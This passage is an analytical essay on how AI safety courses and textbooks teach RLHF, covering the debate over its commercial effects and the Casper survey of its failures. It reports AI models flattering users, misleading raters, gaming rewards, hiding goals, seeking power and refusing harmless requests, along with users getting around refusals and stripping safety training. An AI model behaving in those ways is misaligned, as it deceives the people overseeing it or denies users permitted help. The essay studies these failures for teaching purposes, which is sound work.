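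Sydney makes a poor comparison with ChatGPT even if Microsoft used no RLHF. Sydney could search the web, where some users planted pages for it to find. Parakhin blamed the worst conversations on a tagging fault that confused the model about who had said what, so it continued the user's side of a quarrel. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney often repeated itself, unlike text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, which were trained without RLHF. Habryka suspected better data wouldn't be enough. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

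If Habryka was right about Sydney, ChatGPT was saleable because it mostly didn't threaten people. A lecturer who teaches RLHF as alignment work would cite the same behaviour as the benefit of alignment training. The better the Sydney argument works as evidence that RLHF is commercially important, the harder it is to use as evidence that RLHF has little to do with safety.

### The rule against capability externalities

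Habryka's complaint concerned one technique, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, teaches a general rule that covers it. The rule is to improve safety with as little effect on capabilities as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, devotes a short section to it in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), and the online ML Safety course he built earlier for the Center also teaches it.

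Researchers developed RLHF to make AI systems safer, Hendrycks writes, and it also made large language models better at tasks that users give them. RLHF is his first example of a general capabilities externality, in which safety research raises general capabilities as a side effect and may bring new hazards sooner. General capabilities are abilities that indicate how well a model will do across many tasks, and his list includes reasoning, planning, compressing data and executing instructions. They have a mixed effect on safety. A better planner makes fewer plans that fail, but a system that reasons better may also be better at deceiving people, and one that optimises better may be better at gaming its targets. Scaling models up doesn't remove hazards such as adversarial attacks or hidden behaviours planted by an attacker, so the field needs research aimed at those directly.

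Hendrycks therefore argues that a researcher can't justify a project just by showing that it reduces some hazard, because plenty of ordinary capabilities work does that too. The researcher has to measure the effect on both safety and capabilities and ask whether the project lowers overall risk compared with the most likely alternatives. Hendrycks calls this differential technological development, which means speeding up safety features relative to dangerous ones. He thinks it is achievable. For example, years of work on making image classifiers resist adversarial attacks made them more resistant but no more accurate in general. He says the same of research on transparency, detecting anomalies and finding planted behaviours.

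On a strict reading, a safety course that follows this rule should mention RLHF as a warning and spend its hours on those other subjects. But the rule's list of general capabilities makes the verdict on RLHF less clear than the example suggests. Hendrycks includes executing instructions, which the InstructGPT paper counts as part of being aligned. If RLHF makes a model better at doing what its user asks, his list makes that improvement an externality, even though it is the result the paper intended. Christiano answers that RLHF doesn't appear to increase the capabilities that bear directly on risk, and that it contributes to danger only indirectly, by making AI more useful and so more profitable.

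The other is the comparison with likely alternatives. If the alternative to RLHF was a slightly cruder method that would have sold nearly as well, as Christiano believes, then RLHF added little to capabilities and may pass. If the alternative was a chatbot like Sydney that few companies would dare to release, as Habryka believes, then RLHF added a lot. Nobody can apply the rule without first settling this dispute.

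One student also found the line between safety and capabilities hard to draw. *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review by an oil and gas engineer who had no background in machine learning and warned that some criticisms might only reflect that. The engineer approved of the rule but thought much of the course broke it. Making an image classifier robust to adversarial examples seemed no different in kind from making it a better classifier. Teaching a model to estimate its own uncertainty accurately seemed to make it a better forecaster and so more powerful. The engineer also didn't see why the course treated a score for how well a detector separates normal inputs from unusual ones as mainly a safety metric, but accuracy on a standard set of images as a capabilities metric.

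Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, answered that robustness to attacks and general capabilities are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate. This is a good reply, and it shows why Hendrycks insists on measurement, because the engineer's intuition was plausible but wrong. Woodside conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more correlated with general capabilities. Measurement is also harder than the robustness example suggests. Hendrycks himself reports that language models' scores in subjects as different as philosophy, mathematics and biology have correlations above 0.8, and *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capabilities.

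The textbook's website has three review questions on this section, under the title *Safety and General Capabilities*. They ask students to define differential technological development, give an example of how safety and capabilities are connected, and explain why better capabilities may not improve safety. A student can answer all three without estimating the externality of any piece of research. A course could apply the rule to RLHF by adding measurement to the side-by-side comparison of base, fine-tuned and RLHF models. Students would score each model on refusals and general knowledge, then argue whether the change in refusals justifies the change in general knowledge.

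### Product work under another name

A different critique comes from outside the AI safety community. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, Jessica Dai argued that because of financial incentives, "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise". She was writing mainly about OpenAI and Anthropic, which at the time took alignment most seriously in their public statements but also had product pages, customer testimonials and market share to defend.

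Dai starts from the usual definition of alignment, which she takes from Christiano and which is based on what a person wants. This definition makes the problem tractable, but it assumes that what people want is known, clear and uncontested, and that the person doesn't want something bad. Dai thinks commercial incentives let companies avoid these difficulties. They train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, which are sensible aims for a chatbot, and use something like an average of how raters interpret those words. Choosing values for a useful product is much easier than choosing values that would somehow prevent a catastrophe. RLHF suits the easier task so well that she compares it to a focus group.

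She also thinks RLHF teaches a chatbot to sound good but doesn't change the underlying capabilities that people worried about extinction had feared. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, one named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy and studious. A rule against slurs hadn't removed the stereotype. This was only one informal test of two chatbots, but students could try it themselves.

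A detail in her notes may be better evidence for the classification. Meta used the same techniques on Llama 2 and found them just as useful, though it made no claim to be protecting the world from superintelligence. Its paper presented them as a way to close the gap between openly available models and the most capable private ones.

Dai says it is "a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research are so well designed for building better products. But she doesn't want the companies to stop or researchers to leave the field, and she doesn't claim that these methods will never help with concrete harms. This overlap is a reason for suspicion, but it would also appear if customers and safety researchers wanted some of the same things, such as a model that follows instructions and doesn't make up facts. Incentives explain why companies chose RLHF, but they don't show what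 it fails to prevent.

A lecturer should be careful about combining this critique with Habryka's. Both conclude that RLHF is largely product work, but Habryka fears that the product brings dangerous AI closer, while Dai thinks talk of all-powerful AI is part of the problem because it advertises AI as fit to make consequential decisions. The two critiques also lead to different replacements for the unit on RLHF. A course built on Habryka's worry might turn to problems that companies neglect. Dai points to disciplines including economics, political science, history and Black studies for their accounts of who gets to decide on behalf of others, and to what activists and civil society groups have learned about changing institutions.

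### What companies will do anyway

The argument from neglectedness is simpler than these and doesn't require RLHF to be harmful. The more people already work on a problem, the less one more person usually adds. Companies need human feedback to make their products behave, so they will pay for it whatever safety researchers do. A commenter on one of the field's forums argued that AI companies will of course train their systems to do what the companies want, and that people worry about AI risk because they expect this won't be enough. The commenter concluded that capabilities researchers should work out how to do RLHF, while safety researchers study how it could fall short. For instance, a system might learn to produce whatever earns approval instead of what people want, or it might end up with goals of its own that training never revealed.

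The commenter was trying the argument out and hadn't settled on it, but it is a strong argument when applied to a syllabus. A short course might spend two of its eight sessions on reward models and the reinforcement learning stage. Students would then leave with skills that any large AI company would have taught them in their first month, and with two fewer sessions on problems that hardly anyone would pay them to solve. Students often take these courses to decide on a career. Dai notes that 80,000 Hours, an influential careers organisation, ranked technical work on AI alignment as the most valuable path, and a student who follows that advice into a job refining a chatbot may have misunderstood it.

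The reply on the forum accepted the heuristic but added some exceptions. RLHF research can be worth doing despite being crowded if it is important enough for alignment. There may also be versions of the method that product teams have no reason to try. The example was Redwood Research, a safety organisation that tried to make a reward model's error extremely low. A company can tolerate a chatbot that is occasionally rude, but preventing a catastrophe requires a failure rate close to zero. So a unit on RLHF could pass the neglectedness test if it concentrated on the failures that customers tolerate.

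### Overhang, inevitability and prerequisites

Christiano defends RLHF even if it speeds up dangerous AI. If developers had avoided it, he argues, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He calls this build-up an overhang. He would also rather live in a world where training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than one where they cost $1 billion, because holding back spending early leaves more room for a sudden rise later. He expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thinks an early slowdown helps less than it seems to. He compares keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to delay it, to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public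 against new ones.

One commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone decided not to rush ahead after discovering the overhang. That is true, but it would have required an agreement that didn't exist. A more awkward problem is that the overhang reply depends on RLHF having made a difference. If supervised fine-tuning would have done nearly as well, as Christiano says, then avoiding RLHF would have created hardly any overhang. His two replies are consistent as long as the effect on investment and the overhang are both small, as he believes. Someone who agrees with Habryka that the effect on investment was large should also expect a larger overhang, and would have to argue that early delay is worth more than Christiano thinks.

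One reply is that companies were going to use RLHF sooner or later. Christiano points out that ChatGPT was built by the team of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3 and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, since Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. He wanted examples of RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's. Christiano guessed that his work on language models and RLHF put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten, and that he brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

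One reader argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have done it anyway, and did harm by raising capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner makes a difference, as it does in most of science, and that a harm has to be weighed against benefits before anyone can call the total negative. Still, if RLHF was inevitable, safety researchers deserve less of the credit as well as less of the blame. Their remaining contribution is having started early on what comes next. Inevitability also strengthens the argument from neglectedness, because companies that were bound to adopt a technique will also keep improving it without help.

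These arguments were about research, and they apply less well to teaching. A published method that makes models cheaper to train can speed up the whole industry, but a lecture on a method that every large developer already uses does not. The lecture's wider effect depends on where its students go to work. A lecturer who worries about that can still teach the method and change what students think it achieves.

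Leaving RLHF to other courses is also difficult in practice, because many of the unsolved problems are failures of RLHF. Some of these can be taught without it. The ML Safety review describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and exploited a bug to score highly without playing the game well. It also describes a simulated mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and kept heading for that corner after researchers moved the cheese. These examples show how a target can go wrong and how a system can learn the wrong goal from a good target, and neither involves a reward model or a human rater. But to understand how training can reward a system for misleading its evaluators, students need to know who gives the ratings, what the reward model learns from them and what the language model then does to raise its score. They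 can learn this from the pair of scores, the two formulas and one case, such as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, which is less than a course for engineers would cover. A lecturer can assign the pipeline as reading before the first class and spend the class on the robot hand.

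## The case for teaching RLHF as a partial method with known failures

The large introductory courses in AI safety already do something close to this. They cover the pipeline quickly and spend most of their time on its failures. They treat RLHF as alignment work that explains much of chatbots' good behaviour but won't be enough for far more capable systems. Each shortfall leads to a later topic. People may not be able to judge answers to hard questions unaided, so students need to learn about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on such tasks. A model might behave well only while someone is checking, so students also need interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

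BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses on AI risk, sets out this view in *Problems with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) for AI safety*, an article it assigns to its students. BlueDot credits RLHF with the helpful and mostly inoffensive text that chatbots now produce, then gives seven reasons why it is "insufficient". Four are faults people have already observed. Models flatter users, raters are careless or unrepresentative, users get around models' refusals, and people can strip the safety training out of models with public parameters. The other three are mainly worries about stronger models, which might work out that they are in training, hide goals of their own, or produce work too complicated for anyone to rate.

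Some of the article's evidence isn't about RLHF. For example, the AI that exploited a boat-racing game for points had no human raters. Casper and colleagues point out that learning a reward from people's judgements can reduce this kind of failure compared with a hand-written score. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object, which BlueDot also cites, is a better example because human raters caused the problem.

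### Four versions of one course

BlueDot's course grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading curriculum by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Mitchell Reynolds, who took the course in early 2023, describes BlueDot in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (2023) as a spin-out of Effective Altruism Cambridge that worked with Ngo. The place of RLHF has changed with each version of the course.

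| Version | Unit that contains RLHF | Main core readings on learning from feedback | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's curriculum, 2022 | Learning from humans | Articles on the 2017 paper and on InstructGPT; *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Decomposing tasks for better supervision |
| BlueDot, 2023 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | *Learning from Human Preferences*; *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*; *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* | Goal misgeneralisation |
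| BlueDot, 2024 | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback | A video about GPT-2; *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; *Constitutional AI*; the survey by Casper and colleagues | Scalable oversight |
| BlueDot, 2026 | Training safer models | The same video; *A simple technical explanation of RLH(AI)F*; BlueDot's article on RLHF's problems | More safety techniques |

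In 2022 Ngo's course covered RLHF in a single week with several other methods, including behavioural cloning (copying what people do) and AI-written criticism that helps people notice mistakes. He described a trade-off between power and alignment. A system that copies people has little incentive to misbehave but will struggle to outperform them. RLHF can reward a good result that no person would have thought of, but for the same reason it can reward manipulation or deception. The last core reading was a 2015 essay by Christiano, which Ngo summarised as arguing that these techniques probably can't infer human values reliably. That led to the next week's topic, splitting hard tasks into pieces that people can judge. Ngo told students that those methods were less tested but that there were better reasons to expect them to scale, and that no method yet had both thorough testing and good reasons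 to expect it to scale.

In that week's discussion prompts, Ngo asked both how RLHF might lead to misaligned AGI and whether, safety aside, developers would need RLHF to build AGI at all. Later editions separated the two questions. The second is the capabilities question, and Ngo was raising it before the 2023 argument over ChatGPT.

BlueDot Impact's 2023 course had no unit named after RLHF. Its *Unit 2* included two articles on human feedback alongside readings on badly specified rewards and on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find power and resources useful. Students therefore met RLHF as a response to the difficulty of writing a reward function, as Christiano and colleagues had presented it in 2017.

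In 2024, BlueDot Impact's course gave RLHF its own unit, Unit 3, with the guiding question "Why do AI systems today mostly do what we want?" Unit 2 covered what it takes to make AI systems do what people want, and why that is difficult. Unit 4 covered how to scale human feedback for more powerful models, and Unit 5 covered whether anyone can prevent systems from gaming their overseers. Unit 5 seems to be a late addition, since Adam Jones, who worked on the course, wrote of a new fifth session that added a week to the June 2024 round (Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*).

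The core readings for BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* took two hours and twenty minutes. They began with a video, *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, about an accident that Ziegler and colleagues had reported in 2019. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write, fluently, whatever raters liked least, which was sexually explicit text. In the video, a "values coach" and a "coherence coach" train the model. In a note accompanying *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, its podcast recording of the next reading, BlueDot Impact asked students to match the coaches to parts of the real method. The values coach corresponds to the reward model and the coherence coach to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which are the two terms of the objective in the pipeline's last stage. This is an effective way to teach the formula,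 but the accident was a programmer's mistake, so it is weak evidence about whether a correctly coded version of RLHF would be safe.

BlueDot listed thirteen optional readings in the same unit, starting with Christiano's 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The 2017 paper and the two early language-model papers from OpenAI were also optional. A student who did only the required reading got an explanation of the method, one extension of it and a survey of its faults, but missed the main sources on its origin in safety research and on the dispute over its commercial effect.

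BlueDot redesigned its courses in 2025. BlueDot Impact (2025) described more than fifty interviews with AI safety experts and a new plan based on defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. The plan's five layers range from preventing the training of dangerous models to helping society adapt to AGI. Alignment techniques belong to the third, which constrains what dangerous systems can do. BlueDot's current thirty-hour course, *Technical AI Safety*, lists "alignment and RLHF" among its key techniques, alongside interpretability, evaluations and control.

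RLHF now takes up one part of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, which opens with the question "Can we train AI to be safe?" Students have already read about reward hacking in Unit 1. BlueDot has changed the titles for this material much more than the argument. It first called the part "RLHF and its limits", then renamed it "Teaching AI right from wrong", which would also suit a course that presented RLHF as a success, but kept the same three core readings. The survey by Casper and colleagues and Christiano's post are no longer on the list. A separate BlueDot course puts the same material under the heading "What makes aligning AI difficult?" (BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*).

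### Seventy minutes in March 2024

BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) sets out what students were to do with the 2024 readings in small, facilitated Zoom sessions of an hour and fifty minutes. BlueDot replaced the plan in June, but it is a rare minute-by-minute record of how a course teaches this position.

Before the session, each student had written a plan for using RLHF to build an assistant that follows Wikipedia's manual of style. In the first, thirty-minute activity, students improved that plan with Constitutional AI, starting with an explanation of its two stages. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In the reinforcement learning stage, AI feedback replaces human preferences. Students then described their RLHF design from memory and worked in pairs on a problem with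 it. Wikipedia's manual is 50,000 words long, and a rater who doesn't know it well can't tell which of two answers follows it better. The pairs had to find a solution that used only people, such as giving each rater one chapter, and then one that used AI feedback. BlueDot warned facilitators that this part tends to confuse participants.

The exercise is a good introduction to scalable oversight because students see that their raters aren't good enough for the job. But its subject is house style. A publisher could give the same task to staff building a writing tool, and a student could do it well without thinking about harm.

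The second activity, which lasts forty minutes, covers RLHF's failures. BlueDot gave students a table of ten problems. Each student chose one, guessed why RLHF might cause it, and decided whether it was outer misalignment, inner misalignment or neither. Outer misalignment means the reward fails to capture what people want. Inner misalignment means the reward is right but the system learns some other goal from it, as the simulated mouse did when it headed for the corner after researchers had moved the cheese.

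Two of the ten problems concern security, since users can get around a model's refusals and people can remove its safety training. Six more are things a model may do: flatter the user's opinions, make mistakes that look correct, invent facts, lean towards particular political opinions, refuse to say where to buy "coke" because it takes the word to mean cocaine, or declare love for the user. The last two are tasks too hard for people to judge and mode collapse, in which a model's outputs lose their variety, so that its poems nearly always rhyme.

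Students explained their problem to a partner, moved to a new partner to look for remedies, then spent seven minutes trying to make a real chatbot show the fault. BlueDot had reproduced eight of the ten faults with ChatGPT 3.5, all except the declarations of love and the removal of safety training. The session ended with a group discussion and a few minutes for written takeaways.

Some problems are easy to classify. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, flattery earns a high reward, and the misalignment is outer. The same goes for mistakes that look correct, such as BlueDot's robot hand example. The "coke" refusal is harder to classify. The reward model may have learned to score any mention of drugs badly, in which case the reward is wrong. Or it may score a list of nearby shops above a refusal, and the chatbot refuses anyway because of what it learned from other prompts. To tell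 these apart, a student would need the reward model's scores for both replies, which a chat window doesn't show, so the live test can confirm that a problem exists but not which column it belongs in.

The table also treats RLHF as the cause of all ten failures, but base models invent facts too. Casper and colleagues note that pretrained models also flatter users, and that it is unclear how much of the problem RLHF causes. For declarations of love, BlueDot linked to news coverage of Sydney, which Habryka had cited as evidence of what happens without RLHF. Students could learn about Sydney as either a failure of RLHF or a reason to use it. A column for evidence that RLHF caused each failure would help students more than a third category of misalignment.

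### The survey behind the lesson

The 2024 course took much of its account of RLHF's failures from a survey by Casper and colleagues, which classifies 23 problems in two ways. The first is by where the problem arises: in the human feedback, in the reward model, in the policy (the model that reinforcement learning trains), or in training the reward model and policy together. The second is by whether better RLHF could fix the problem. They call it tractable if so and fundamental if not.

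| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Human feedback best shows the difference between tractable and fundamental problems. People make careless mistakes because they are tired or paid per item, and a company can check their work or pay them differently. The survey counts this as tractable, although nobody will eliminate such mistakes. The robot hand problem is tractable too, because the raters couldn't see enough. But people also judge difficult work badly when they have all the information and unlimited time, which is a fundamental problem that gets worse as models take on harder tasks. The survey cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people checked summaries written by a model and, with no time limit, missed more than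 half of the critical errors.

Another fundamental problem comes from the comparisons themselves. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to a rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. Counting only the value the rater notices, B is worth 4 on average, four times as much as A. Yet the rater picks A in 60% of comparisons, because a comparison records which answer won and not by how much. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that 60% into a reward gap of

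$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of A. If the starting model is equally likely to write either type and $\beta$ is 0.25, the trained model will write A about 84% of the time. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort only makes the 0.41 more precise. Asking raters for scores would capture the difference in size, but people find it harder to give scores than to choose between two answers, and they are less consistent about it. Casper and colleagues conclude that any form of feedback trades richness against efficiency.

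The survey's main claim about the reward model is that a single function can't represent people who disagree. The standard method treats differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences win. Even when raters agree, many different reward models fit the same comparisons, and some of them will score new kinds of answers badly. The policy problems are different because they can occur even when the reward is exactly right. A policy may have learned something that was only correlated with the reward in training, and it may pursue that instead when circumstances change.

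The survey's weakest and most alarming entry is that optimal reinforcement learning agents tend to seek power, which Casper and colleagues classify as a fundamental problem. The support is largely theoretical. In their main example for chatbots, which is hypothetical, a question-answering model has an incentive to steer people away from topics it finds hard. They also cite flattery as an example of power-seeking, though a model can flatter someone without seeking power in any ordinary sense. A lecturer who assigns the survey should point out that its 23 entries don't all rest on the same kind of evidence, and that Casper and colleagues say the line between tractable and fundamental problems isn't sharp.

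In their survey, Casper and colleagues advise against relying on RLHF alone. They recommend several safety measures that fail in different ways, which they compare to stacked slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. BlueDot used the same image two years later to explain its redesign. Casper and colleagues also caution that many of RLHF's problems affect other methods, so it may be hard to find measures that fail independently.

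### Which problems researchers have taken up

Much of the later work these courses assign concerns people's inability to judge hard tasks. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper, said in a 2024 talk that supervising AI on hard tasks was what interested him most, and called it a problem "we all need to solve" (Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The part of BlueDot's current course that follows RLHF is mostly about this problem. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* offers optional readings on debates between strong models judged by weaker ones, and on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. BlueDot doesn't present either method as a solution.

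Researchers have also studied reward models that score unfamiliar answers inaccurately. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Gopalan (2024) described an ongoing project with a student on how robust RLHF is, under a title that proposes accounting for the reward model's uncertainty. Casper and colleagues had made a similar suggestion, to train several reward models and watch for disagreement among them. A 2025 paper from Anthropic and Redwood Research examined the effects of reward hacking in a company's own training process. The 2024 BlueDot unit included a later paper on raters who deliberately corrupt the feedback, which the survey had listed as a risk without settling whether it was feasible. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, released in 2024, address the more ordinary problem of raters who lack precise instructions.

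The courses pay much less attention to disagreement among raters. No title on BlueDot's current lists for this unit, or on MIT's equivalent list, is about whose preferences a reward model should represent when people want different things. Dai made a similar complaint about alignment research at companies.

### MIT's reading group

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week introduction with no work outside the weekly meetings. It makes the same broad argument but covers RLHF at a different point, in the week on outer alignment, before the weeks on inner alignment, threat models, and control and scalable oversight.

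The core readings in MAIA's *Week 2* start with a 2020 article on specification gaming, in which systems satisfy the letter of an objective but miss its purpose. OpenAI's 2022 article *Aligning language models to follow instructions* comes next. It announced InstructGPT, and its title describes the work as alignment. The reading after that is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues on models that become better at convincing people they are right. The survey by Casper and colleagues is only recommended. This is an efficient way to teach the position, because students read the developers' own case for the method and then a specific experiment that counts against it. They miss the survey's range, but they can examine how one failure happened.

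Putting RLHF under outer alignment could easily leave students thinking, at the end of Week 2, that a good enough reward model would solve alignment. The survey's two fundamental policy problems can arise even with a perfect reward, so they belong to the following week. BlueDot's table avoided this misunderstanding by leaving the sorting to the students.

MAIA also builds a conclusion into one of its learning objectives, which is that fellows should be able to judge how RLHF and similar methods "somewhat improve alignment while still leaving important gaps". A fellow who concluded that RLHF had made no difference to alignment, or that the gaps were closing, would fail the objective as written.

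### A label that students inherit

MAIA's wording points to the main objection to this framing, which is that courses of this kind argue at length about whether RLHF is enough but rarely about whether it is alignment work. In an introductory post on RLHF, BlueDot Impact calls it the most resource-intensive stage of "the alignment process". It also counts supervised fine-tuning as an alignment technique, because a raw model only predicts text and much of that text doesn't help anyone. By that reasoning, nearly anything that makes a base model useful is alignment. Habryka and Dai would both reject the classification, but a student who does only the required reading may never learn that anyone disputes it.

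The lists of failures also leave out the complaint that RLHF made language models easier to sell and so brought dangerous systems closer. BlueDot's seven weaknesses, its ten classroom problems and the survey's 23 are all about whether the trained model behaves well. That is reasonable for a survey of technical flaws, but a course that relies on the survey alone for its criticism of RLHF omits the objection that some safety researchers consider most serious. In 2024 BlueDot's students could find that objection through Christiano's post, an optional reading that is itself a defence of RLHF.

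BlueDot can fairly reply that its 2024 course, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, was for people interested in alignment research. BlueDot told applicants on the course website that it wasn't meant to teach general machine learning engineers the common techniques for making systems safer. Students who learn about RLHF mainly to find out what it can't do seem less likely than most to spend their careers refining it. The reply is weaker for the current course, which recruits engineers from industry and lists the big AI companies' safety teams among the places its alumni go.

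RLHF fails in the same ways whatever a course calls it, since raters will still reward errors they can't spot. The label matters more when students come to the remedies. If people get better at judging difficult answers, developers can train models to give better ones, and customers will pay for those. Product teams therefore have their own reasons to ask the guiding question of BlueDot's Unit 4, about scaling human feedback for more powerful models. A student who skipped the capability question in Unit 3 can't tell whether a piece of work on scalable oversight is something companies would do anyway.

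Adding the question would take a few minutes. A course could use Ngo's old prompt about whether AGI needs RLHF, or the prompt BlueDot used to open the March 2024 session, which asked why anyone should use RLHF instead of supervised fine-tuning on people's demonstrations. Christiano and Habryka disagreed about the latter, and a facilitator who knew of their argument could have spent ten minutes on it.

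When students look for remedies for the ten problems, they could also say whether a company would pay for each one. Customers complain about invented facts, pointless refusals and declarations of love from a search engine, so companies have good reason to fix those. The incentive to fix flattery is less clear, because many users enjoy it. Remedies for mistakes that look correct are the hardest to sell, because neither the rater nor the customer has noticed the mistakes.

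## How university courses and textbooks place RLHF

University lecturers in AI safety tend to argue about RLHF less than BlueDot does. Students need to know how developers trained a chatbot to refuse requests before they can follow a class on getting around its refusals. Lecturers therefore often teach RLHF in the second or third week, alongside pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, as background for the rest of the course.

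The placement of RLHF varies across four courses taught for credit. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, taught Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate course in AI safety. In the same term, Yu-Xiang Wang taught UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, and Stanford (2025) ran CS120, an introduction to AI safety. Roger Grosse taught the winter 2024 graduate course on alignment that many people know from its Notion site. The University of Toronto (2024) course site lists office hours in Pratt 290F, Grosse's office, and his *Past Courses* page at the university lists "AI Alignment" in that term.

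Three textbooks differ at least as much as the courses do. Hendrycks wrote his for the Center for AI Safety. The French Centre for AI Safety publishes one online that covers RLHF in a section called *Learning from feedback*. Lambert accompanied his RLHF Book with a lecture course in March 2026. University lecturers rarely publish an objective for a single class, so the table mostly gives the aims of whole courses.

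| Course or book | Where RLHF appears | Aim | Main readings | What students do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, CS 2881R | "Modern LLM Training", week 2 | Understand challenges in alignment and safety | InstructGPT; Constitutional AI; two DeepSeek papers; deliberative alignment | Reproduce safety papers in code; research project |
| UC San Diego, DSC 291 | "Post-Training & Safety Alignment", in a week on language and diffusion models | Learn how to train models to be aligned (this lecture) | Slides draw on InstructGPT, direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI | Weekly group homework; quiz; project |
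| Stanford, CS120 | Two lectures on reward functions and human preferences, week 2 | Assess and contribute to safe AI development | Research papers, probably including the survey by Casper and colleagues | Weekly quizzes; project, which need not involve code |
| University of Toronto, AI Alignment | Practical techniques, in the second half | Learn to do research in alignment | Research papers where they exist | Two written homeworks; paper presentation; project |
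| Hendrycks's textbook | "Safety and General Capabilities" | Explain why research should favour safety over general capabilities | The textbook | Three review questions |
| French Centre for AI Safety's textbook | "Learning from feedback", under reward misspecification | Understand attempts to fix badly specified rewards | The 2017 paper; InstructGPT; Constitutional AI; the survey by Casper and colleagues | Think through a reward function for a backflip |
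| Lambert's book and course | Throughout | Learn the core methods of post-training | The book | Run code for the algorithms; compare outputs from before and after a training stage |

### Both labels on one slide

Wang's *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (2025) has both labels in its title. He begins by illustrating the alignment problem with Asimov's three laws of robotics, a robot given contradictory orders, and a robot told to develop a cure for cancer. He then compares GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users, to Instagram and TikTok, which recommend whatever people have already liked. Two students present OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave.

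The next slide, on how to train models to be aligned, lists RLHF, its AI-feedback variant, direct preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning. At the bottom, Wang adds that these "post-training" methods are "not just for safety but also for improving instruction-following" and reasoning ability, and for reducing hallucination (invented facts).

The extra uses on that list include both alignment and capabilities work. Ouyang and colleagues' definition of alignment includes following instructions, while almost anyone would call reasoning ability a capability. Hallucination could be either, since a model may invent a fact because it doesn't know the answer or because training never rewarded it for admitting that. A Princeton lecture that took its examples from GPT-3 separated the two more firmly, teaching that alignment mostly does not focus on malicious use or failures of capability.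 Wang does not make this distinction. Neither does the lecturer of UMass' *CS 690S*, who does not adhere to any particular definition of alignment when surveying how researchers have tried to control AI systems.

The next several slides derive the method and hardly mention safety. Wang treats writing as a series of decisions. The text so far, "To be or not to", is the state, the next word, "be", is the action, and the longer text is the new state. Pretraining then amounts to imitating human writers, and he asks whether a model could learn to do better than them. That requires a definition of "better", so he assigns rewards to replies to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything, giving 95 to the answer 42 and 100 to a reply that asks what the question is.

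The average reward $V$ of a model $\pi$ is the sum, over every answer $u$, of the probability of $u$ times its reward $r(u)$. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla V = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(u)\; r(u)\right]$$

Developers have the model write some answers, then adjust its parameters to make each answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. An answer with a reward of 2.0 counts twice as much in the update as one with a reward of 1.0. The derivation works for any reward, so a lecturer can teach it as either alignment work or capabilities training.

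Wang then introduces human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula. He returns to safety with Constitutional AI, using the example of a model that withdraws its own advice on hacking into a neighbour's wifi. He explains that AI judges use OpenAI's Spec and Anthropic's constitution as rubrics for safety evaluation, critiques and training.

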